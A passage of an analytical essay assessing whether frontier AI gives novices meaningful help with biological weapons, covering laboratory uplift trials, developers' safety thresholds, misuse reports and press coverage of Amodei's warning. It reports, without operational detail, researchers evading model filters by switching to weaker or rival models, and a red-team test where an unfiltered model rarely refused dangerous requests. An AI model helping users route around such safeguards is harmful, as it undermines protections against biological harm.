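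That effect is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the LLMs often did better alone than the novices did with them. When the task is to produce a correct written answer, a participant can succeed by copying what the model wrote, so the trial mostly measures the model's ability. OpenAI had noticed a milder version of this problem in 2024, when participants with GPT-4 wrote longer and more detailed answers. It suspected that people without GPT-4 had found some of the same details but hadn't written them down.

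### A small pilot in the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift from Claude, and was more surprised that the group with only the internet did well on every task.

When a control group succeeds at nearly everything, an AI model has almost no room to improve on it. Eight people were also far too few to show a difference reliably. If there had been four in each group, and all four with Claude had succeeded but only two of the others, chance alone would put both failures in the control group about one time in five. The pilot did suggest that beginners can learn some laboratory work from written and online sources, without a teacher. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many people thought,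 but it recognised that the procedures were easy and helped pay for a much larger trial.

### The trial with 153 novices

The larger trial ran from June to August 2025, about two years after Amodei made his two-to-three-year forecast. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and had a researcher on the team, described the question as whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they could not otherwise do. This is close to Amodei's claim that more people would become capable of an attack.

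Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the separate filters that block dangerous answers. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

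The participants had 39 sessions of four hours, spread over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff told them what to achieve, but they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

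The nonprofit research group Active Site ran the trial with funding from the Packard Foundation; Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics; and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic contributed. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the participants began, so they could not choose a more favorable one later.

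By that measure, AI made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with LLMs cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

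The interval is so wide because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent in the control group and 40 percent with LLMs. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Finding no significant difference is therefore much weaker than showing that LLMs made no difference, though a very large effect is unlikely.

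The other results lean slightly in favour of the LLMs:

- **Growing cells.** About 69 percent of the LLM group succeeded, against 55 percent of the control group, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, and the p-value was 0.025. The LLM group also finished about six days sooner.
- **All five tasks combined.** Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86 percent.
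- **Partial progress.** More people in the LLM group got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The result for growing cells is the most solid of these, although Hong and colleagues made several comparisons and did not correct for that. They decided to combine the tasks only after seeing how few people had finished. The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead carries over into later steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that was not statistically significant, which is fair, as is the researchers' own description of the benefit as modest.

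Biologists and forecasters with good records had expected more. Before the results came out, they predicted that 12 percent of the control group and 27 percent of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a future trial found that LLMs made success five times as likely, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become only about twice as likely.

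### Why better plans did not become better laboratory work

Part of the gap between the results of written and laboratory trials comes from how researchers score them. A written plan with eight good steps out of ten gets a high mark, even though two bad steps in a laboratory project usually mean it produces nothing. The results from the 153 novices fit this pattern: the LLM group was further along at almost every stage but no more successful at the end.

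In the 2025 trial, the models generally gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, mistakes that novices would have had trouble noticing. People with LLMs ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right ones.

Participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 percent never uploaded a picture of their work, an obvious step when cells look wrong and you don't know why. Better technique would probably have helped some of them. However, those who used LLMs more did not do better at growing cells, and OpenAI had found in 2024 that experience with LLMs made no difference to accuracy. Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that an LLM would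 have helped.

The safe tasks used in place of weapons work can make that work look easier or harder than it is. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, set the tasks separately and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain the supplies and carry out the whole process without being noticed. But the volunteers were paid by the hour, worked alone and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined group could work for much longer than 156 hours. These differences affect the groups with and without AI alike, so they matter more for estimating how many people could succeed than for judging whether AI helps them.

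Trials also take so long that the models are old when the results appear. A participant in a 2025 meeting, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), complained that the research then shaping policy was from 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The laboratory trial was quicker, but OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was still running. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. The models it tested were about a year old when Amodei's forecast window closed in July 2026.

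There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The nearest substitute is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts from the 2025 trial. They found that the LLMs had frequently given incorrect advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. In one example, an older model chose the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, and a newer one got both right.

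This supports Amodei's forecast because it means that some of the novices failed because the 2025 models lacked knowledge that he expected later models to supply. But Rodriguez and colleagues studied the advice rather than new attempts to follow it in a laboratory.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Both sides of this dispute can cite the trial with 153 novices. Those who think tacit knowledge protects the public can point out that 144 people failed to complete the core tasks, despite having a good laboratory and eight weeks. Both groups of participants also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any LLM, apparently because watching somebody handle cells taught them things that reading did not.

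Sceptics can point to the control group, where more than half of the people managed to grow cells without AI. Hong and colleagues had thought this would be hard to learn without a teacher, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Five people in the group, about one in 15, completed all three core tasks. That is a small proportion, but a real attack would not need most beginners to succeed.

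In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) call lab inexperience a weak security strategy. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. They also object that people use "tacit knowledge" for any kind of know-how, which makes the barrier sound more solid than it is. Some of that know-how, such as choosing the right material, is not physical, and an LLM can supply it in words.

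Jia and colleagues are right that the term "tacit knowledge" hides a distinction, and the transcripts support them. If wrong advice stopped many of the novices, it was a mistake to blame all their failures on poor manual skill. But calling the barrier a myth goes too far, because basic skills were still difficult. Of the 76 people in the control group, 42 learned to grow cells and only five completed the core tasks. Tacit knowledge is better understood as several barriers of varying difficulty. Better models will lower some of them but may barely affect others.

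Automated laboratories might further lower the barriers for novices. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI systems turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments, so the person making a request needs much less practical skill than usual. People still built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. Its builders did not measure how much it would help a novice. If such laboratories become common, trials in which people do everything by hand will no longer be a good guide to what a beginner with AI can achieve.

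## What use of released models and developers' risk decisions show

Laboratory trials take months, and leading AI companies release new models several times a year, so developers had to decide how to protect each model before anyone knew whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. Their decisions between July 2025 and July 2026, the period of Amodei's forecast, show how seriously they took the danger. Anthropic has also published an account of how some people used its models in biology. Most of this evidence comes from companies judging their own products.

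### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). With earlier models, it had relied mainly on training them to refuse dangerous requests and on defences against opportunistic thieves. For Opus 4, it added separate filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. It also used more than 100 security controls to make it harder for sophisticated criminals or terrorists to steal the model.

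Anthropic meant the filters to stop people from extracting a long chain of help with a weapon, beyond what they could get without an LLM. It did not try to block every publicly available fact. This fits Amodei's worry in 2023 that a model could supply all the missing pieces together.

When Anthropic activated stronger protections for Opus 4, it wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed it did not. Its rules required the protections unless it could show that a model was far enough below the danger level. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background to develop biological weapons. It placed the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons among low-probability, high-impact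 scenarios.

Being unable to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence of it than finding it. A doctor who can't rule out a broken wrist will splint it, and many of those wrists turn out to be sprained. A company can also become unable to rule out danger because its tests are now too easy. If a model gets nearly everything right, its score no longer shows how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure.

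The decision is still somewhat informative. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, so the test results must have become more worrying. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that for some models the filters came close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. A company that pays this much probably believes the danger is possible, although Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution.

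OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks. For the first time, it treated a product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The label is for abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. OpenAI had already announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was adding safeguards as its models improved.

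OpenAI admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the classification as a precaution in *Risky Business*. OpenAI was still applying the classification more than a year later, in its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

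Two leading developers had therefore stopped assuming that their best models were harmless just as the period Amodei had forecast began, which gives some support to his dates. But the companies watch each other closely, and one that skips a precaution its rival has taken may look reckless, so their decisions are probably weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### Two thresholds in 2026

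By 2026, Anthropic was using separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the very rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The lower threshold is the better test of Amodei's forecast, which was about how many people could carry out an attack. The higher threshold is closer to Matheny's concern that AI could make the worst weapons worse.

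In June 2026, Anthropic treated its new top model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. *Claude Fable 5*, the system card in which Anthropic reports its tests, calls the decision about the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic came to the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. In later system cards, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold in September and judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. It was less worried about Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model. Anthropic thought that model gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was not certain.

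"Treated as" is again precautionary language. Anthropic went further on August 7, 2026, a week after the forecast window closed. It wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else." This is very close to what Amodei told the senators about Google and textbooks, and much stronger than the company's statement about Opus 4. But Anthropic did not specify how much skill the user would need, and the same post discusses government weapons programmes, which already have trained staff. The post therefore supports Amodei's claim about missing knowledge more clearly than his claim about how many people could use it.

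*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic that the September model had probably not crossed the higher threshold. But it pointed out that the conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had let outside organisations examine the model for some other dangers, but reported no such check for chemistry and biology, more than three years after Amodei asked the Senate to make outside testing compulsory.

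Anthropic had also reworded the higher threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording described helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet, and a model that could significantly help well-resourced attackers might have met the old one.

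Outside testing can find weaknesses that a developer has not fixed, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that began three weeks before the model's release in November. SecureBio found that the model was highly capable in biology but not a distinct jump over earlier models. It also found that an early version, tested with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests that earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so an ordinary user would probably never have encountered the problem, but one of the two layers of protection had almost failed.

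### Why Anthropic loosened its restrictions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a filter detected one, the system passed it to a less capable Claude model. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that researchers complained this was too strict. In August, the company rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter.

In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85 percent. People could now use Fable 5 to understand their lab results or study for a biology course. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* fairly described the change as "a rewrite, not a removal".

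The 85 percent figure measures convenience for users and is weak evidence about danger. If the filter used to block 1,000 questions and now blocks 150, the 850 it now allows may all be harmless, or a few may be very dangerous. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but did not publish how often it missed them.

The weaker model was Opus 5, which Anthropic also treated as having reached the lower threshold. Sending a question to it removed only the extra help that Fable 5 could give, which would probably matter most to somebody with training. The public still depended on Opus 5's own safeguards for protection against a novice interested in a known weapon.

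### Five cases of worrying research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, is the most detailed public report on real use of released models. It covers user accounts that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases in biology. The people in those cases were working scientists, and Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries because publicity could endanger them.

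One case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to make a virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a business that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The business also arranged for another company's more permissive model to answer questions that Claude refused.

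In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these two models gave limited help, mostly with clerical data work and study planning.

Filters did not stop the other three projects. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a full grant application for research on how to weaken a family of viruses, and the same knowledge could help someone strengthen them. Two other researchers worked on toxins, largely to develop medicines, though one told Claude to keep progress reports vague about the project's subject. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause mass casualties, and these projects fell outside that scope.

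Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Research that makes a pathogen more dangerous can also help people recognise a natural threat or develop a vaccine, and someone planning a weapon would have good reason to describe the work that way. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that nobody announces a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The newspaper called the cases "potential plots", which goes a little beyond the evidence. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went much further and reported that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic had not established.

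Anthropic also did not report a finished weapon, a release or an injury. It presented the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers routinely evading its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It chose unusually notable cases, so they can't show how common such work is. When it searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

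The cases add little to the argument about novices, because these users already had scientific training and, in several cases, apparently laboratories and materials. They matter more for the future of skilled research. Anthropic wrote that its tests had clearly shown its 2025 Claude models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It could no longer give that assurance about its 2026 models. This does not contradict the ASL-3 decision, which was about people with much less training.

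They also provide mixed evidence on Amodei's claim about safeguards. Filters kept the most worrying requests away from Anthropic's stronger models, but the scientists could turn to weaker models or to another company, and a banned operator could return. If a rival's model is good enough, blocking a request on Claude may not reduce the danger much, because the user can get help from that model instead.

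Raj Panjabi (2026), who led biosecurity work in the Biden White House, argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that the useful question was what the AI could and could not help a person do. He thought alarm and relief were both the wrong reaction to the report. The evidence he was waiting for in October 2026 included a person without advanced biological training using AI to solve experimental problems that had previously required an expert, and none of Anthropic's five cases is an example of this.

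### Models that no company can monitor

In July 2026, OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese open-weight models lacked the kinds of protection built into American companies' models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI competes with these free models, so it had an interest in the result.

American government testers reported more mixed results. NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist attempts to get around its training better than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST also noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get past its safeguards, however good. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability, but far behind in safety.

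Amodei's written forecast applied to a world without appropriate safeguards. By July 2026, open-weight models could fairly be described that way, even though the leading American companies had added filters to their own models. GLM-5.2, which anybody could download, probably had about as much practical knowledge of virology as the commercial models that had worried their developers a year earlier, judging by its score on the Virology Capabilities Test.

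If the 2025 models would have been dangerous without safeguards, anyone can now download a comparably dangerous model for free. But if GLM-5.2 adds little to what a novice can do, the 2025 models probably didn't add much either, and the companies' precautions that year protected the public against a danger that did not yet exist. A laboratory trial with an open-weight model that has no safeguards would help show which is true.

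### What a year without an attack would show

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that people had used LLMs in attacks, but not in biological ones. A simple calculation shows that even if no one used an LLM in a biological attack during the whole forecast window, this would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

Suppose that without AI, a serious biological attack would happen on average once every 20 years. Any single year would then have about a 95 percent chance of passing without an attack. If AI tripled the rate, that chance would still be about 86 percent. Someone who initially thought AI was equally likely to have tripled the rate or left it unchanged should, after one year without an attack, think there is about a 52 percent chance that the rate is unchanged. It would take decades without an attack to settle the question this way, and the models would change long before then.

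Safeguards may also have prevented attacks. A company such as Anthropic cannot see what people do with a competitor's product or a downloaded model, and police or intelligence services may keep a foiled plot secret. Preparing an attack could take months, so an attempt that began during the forecast period might come to light only after the period ended.

This uncertainty does not support Amodei's position. Hidden plots are possible, but that is not evidence that they exist, and the same gaps in knowledge would remain even if LLMs were useless to attackers.

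### How Amodei saw the danger in 2026

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that people able to make a biological weapon rarely want to use one, because they probably have a doctorate, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose. AI could give the same ability to a "disturbed loner" who has none of these reasons to hold back.

Amodei acknowledged that skilled attackers existed before AI, such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs by post, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with a nerve agent in Tokyo in 1995. None had used a contagious biological weapon, which he thought was beyond even their abilities. This supports his view that such attacks have been difficult, but it is also a reason to doubt that a chatbot's explanations would be enough, since even an organised group with technical skill could not carry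 one out.

Amodei also complained that sceptics had changed their argument. In 2023 they had told him that LLMs offered nothing beyond what Google did. When it became clear that models did add something, he wrote, they objected that the help did not cover the whole process of acquiring a weapon. But the second objection is reasonable even though the first was wrong, because his own forecast was about *all* the missing pieces.

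Amodei described the ASL-3 decision with more certainty than Anthropic had at the time. He wrote that the measurements behind his estimate of a doubled or tripled chance of success had led Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. In May 2025, the company had said only that it did not yet know whether the model needed them. Anthropic may have learned more after the release, but Amodei does not say in the essay what it knew when it made the decision and what it found later.

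Amodei said it would be "very flimsy protection" if violent people were uninterested in biological weapons. Some terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and even if the motive is very rare, one attacker is enough. He expected vaccines and other defences to help less than prevention, because a contagious disease spreads by itself while a response needs many people to organise quickly. He also feared that companies would remove their filters to save money, since they were free to do so. He therefore thought it might soon be time for a law specifically on AI and biological weapons.

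## How the press reported the warning and what critics said

Five large news organisations reported on the hearing the same day. Their readers got quite different ideas of how likely the danger was, how soon it might arrive and what evidence Amodei had for it.

### The first reports

In the Reuters article *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz quoted Amodei's finding that AI tools could fill in some of the difficult steps, but left out the end of his sentence, where he said they did so "incompletely and unreliably". She also quoted him as saying that AI posed a grave threat to national security "by enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, those are parts of two separate sentences. The one about enabling attacks also contains the "substantial risk" and the two-to-three-year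 timeframe, both of which the article omitted.

But Bartz also understated the warning by writing that, according to Amodei, AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. He had said that it could already help a little. She may have worked partly from prepared texts, because she quotes a sentence about human extinction from Blumenthal's opening remarks that does not appear in the transcript.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) described a "possibility" that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce, but gave no date and did not mention Anthropic's study. It also attributed to Amodei a warning that AI was much closer to overtaking human intelligence than expected, although that was Bengio's subject.

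The Washington Post, in a report the Press Herald also carried, said near the top that the danger could come "in as little as two years" and further down that it was two or three years away. The report did not mention the study or that current models were unreliable, but it was the only one of the five to mention that sceptics thought hype could help companies sell AI.

The fullest accounts came from Fox News and The Washington Times (2023). Fox News quoted nearly the whole forecast, and its first sentence, about giving bad actors the "capacity" for an attack, was close to Amodei's written wording. The Washington Times kept the same qualifications but opened with a warning that AI "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", which would have made Amodei seem certain to anyone who read only that sentence. The paper also reported that Anthropic had raised the same threat at a meeting with the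 UN Security Council earlier that month.

| Report | "Incompletely and unreliably" | Two to three years | How likely | Mentions the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (Bartz) | No | No | "Medium-term" risk | Yes |
| Bloomberg | No | No | "Possibility" | No |
| The Washington Post (Press Herald) | No | Yes | "Could" | No |
| Fox News | Yes | Yes | "Substantial risk" | Yes |
| The Washington Times | Yes | Yes | "Substantial risk", but "will" in the first sentence | Yes |

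None of the five quoted the condition about guardrails, which was in Amodei's written testimony but not in his speech. The Washington Post came closest by quoting his later remark that "we're going to have a bad time" without restraints on AI systems.

The three organisations that mentioned the study did not tell readers that its results were unpublished. Anthropic posted its short account only the next day, so reporters could not have known how little it would contain. They could still have said that nobody outside a small group could check the claim.

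### Did both parties raise the alarm?

Bartz wrote in the article's first sentence that Democratic and Republican senators expressed alarm about malevolent uses of AI and focused on a biological attack. Senators from both parties did express alarm, but only Blumenthal, a Democrat, spoke about biology.

The only Republican in Bartz's report is Hawley, who called for safeguards to make sure that AI is good for the American people. In the transcript, he said this while listing his priorities for legislation, which were workers, children, consumers and national security. He then turned to the profits of Google, Microsoft and Meta. He called a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI "the true nightmare". Blackburn, the other Republican present, asked about privacy and musicians.

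Someone who saw only Bartz's headline could easily have concluded that Congress was close to agreeing on a law about biological weapons.

### How the claim grew

Some later versions of the warning went further than the evidence. The essay *Propaganda or Science* describes one in GovAI's 2023 paper on open-weight models, which stated that red teaming of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk". The original worry was about the models of 2025 and 2026, but the paper presented it as a finding about a model already on sale. The paper cited Anthropic's post, which had called the effects of current models "likely small today", and a Washington Post article about Amodei's testimony. If that was the article the Press Herald carried, it did not mention any tests of Claude.

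In August 2024, Bloomberg Law published a feature titled *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession*. It opens with Casagrande, whose firm had tested Anthropic's models, taking test tubes of ingredients to a White House briefing. According to the feature, a chatbot "had given him the deadly recipe." The ingredients could cause a pandemic only "if assembled correctly", a step where tacit knowledge matters. Casagrande was a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, so what he could do with a chatbot's advice is poor evidence of what a beginner could do. The "AI-Made Bioweapons" in the headline did not exist. Casagrande's written statement of December 2023 had been more careful than the feature.

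A headline can also remove the doubt from a cautious article. Hiebert's 2025 essay *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* posed the risk as a question. In July 2025, Unpublished ran what appears to be the same essay under the title *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*. Researchers were still studying whether that was true, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices was not yet over.

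By August 2026, public discussion of the risk included a possible death toll. Sanders (2026), an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg that AI had been used to create new viruses, and that such work could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. Amodei's forecast gave no death toll and concerned how many people could carry out an attack, whereas Sanders was worried about new and worse weapons.

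Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was more careful than most of the 2023 reports, because it included the kind of condition they left out. When Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, it reported that he expected civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI "absent smart, speedy intervention".

### Did the warning serve Anthropic?

The oldest version of this criticism is that frightening claims are good advertising, since a chatbot that could help make a weapon must be very capable. The sceptics in the Washington Post's report had this kind of benefit in mind. The report also mentioned Google's investment in Anthropic, which Hawley had asked about.

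Regulation could also help a large company. A company with a rich investor can afford safety tests and licences more easily than a small rival, and strict rules on open-weight models would limit products that compete with Claude. At the hearing, Blumenthal warned that agencies often become "captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate." He wanted to let people sue AI companies as a check on this.

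In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development, critics on the left and right accused the companies of acting for money. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending their investors' money so fast. A company spending that fast would save money if its rivals agreed to slow down too. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab.

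Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made almost the opposite complaint in a letter to Amodei on October 5, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and asked him to explain how AI could defend the country against such threats.

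The passages Stan quotes are about extinction rather than biological weapons. They are also hard to reconcile with the advertising theory. The sceptics of 2023 thought frightening claims helped to sell AI, whereas Moreno thought they were inconsistent with selling shares in it. Fear could attract some customers and put off some investors, but then it is hard to say whether frightening claims serve Anthropic's interests.

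Amodei has rejected the label of alarmist. In his January 2026 essay he criticised AI "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in exaggerated language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). The defence is slightly awkward because his Senate testimony dates from the same period. But he did not think the danger itself had been exaggerated, writing in a passage quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

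Amodei's better reply is that he asked for rules that would bind Anthropic. He told the senators that "private action is not enough" and that he wanted rigorous standards for "our own companies". The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that in June 2025 he opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". A company that only wanted to avoid rules would have welcomed the plan. His opposition does not fully answer the worry about large companies, because they can also cope with state laws more easily than small ones.

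The warnings also did political damage. Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (October 2026) that lawmakers and White House figures had come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability. In *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, Bonifacic (2026) thought Anthropic's listing documents showed that the company was rightly worried about regulation. If the warnings were advertising, they had come to hurt the company, though Amodei could hardly have predicted that in 2023.

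The most damaging evidence concerns Anthropic's response to a proposed binding government rule. In October 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Blumenthal wrote to the Trump administration about a draft from that May that would have required a 60-day government assessment of frontier models and allowed the government to block those with unacceptable risks. According to 李's article *共和党斥AI危险论*, for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, the senators said, citing press reports, that the administration made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

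If those reports are right, Anthropic resisted something close to what Amodei had asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for three years earlier, though it may have objected only to details of the draft. A company's lobbying is still better evidence of its interests than a guess about its advertising, and this episode suggests that Anthropic's support for mandatory testing had limits.

A commercial motive is a good reason to check Amodei's claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some people with no stake in Anthropic were also worried. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expected people to start sending biology questions to AI agents, which would run specialised biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language (Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). Most of those tools are open source and have no safeguards.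 Moulange expected this to happen over the next few years, so his view supports Amodei's general concern more than Amodei's timeline.

### Was the case against open-weight models too thin?

In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models because of biological weapons must show two things: that an LLM provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn used atomic bombs as an example that fails the second test. The main obstacle there is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would do little. If missing knowledge were only 0.1 percent of the difficulty, even a perfect teacher could remove only that 0.1 percent.

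1a3orn did not consider passing both tests enough, and also wanted to count what society would lose without open models. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people. 1a3orn argued that if open models led to faster cures for several cancers, that benefit could outweigh the harm of even a hundred such attacks. This comparison assumes that AI would cause more small attacks, whereas Amodei was worried about large ones.

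By these standards, 1a3orn found no good evidence in the biological sources that GovAI's paper cited. For example, the paper cited OpenAI's GPT-4 safety report as evidence that models could reduce the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens. The closest passage 1a3orn found was about GPT-4 redesigning compounds already described online. Apart from Anthropic's unpublished results, the case depended on the MIT classroom exercise. 1a3orn also objected that one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, had funded almost all the weak papers, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts.

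The best reply is that GovAI was writing about future models. A commenter under *Propaganda or Science* pointed out a footnote in GovAI's paper saying that the authors do not claim existing models are already too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this, but complained that the paper made predictions about models that might be far in the future while recommending policies to start soon. One of the paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of its biological sources. SecureBio researchers who had written a similar paper also agreed that, without a comparison with a search engine, their paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk.

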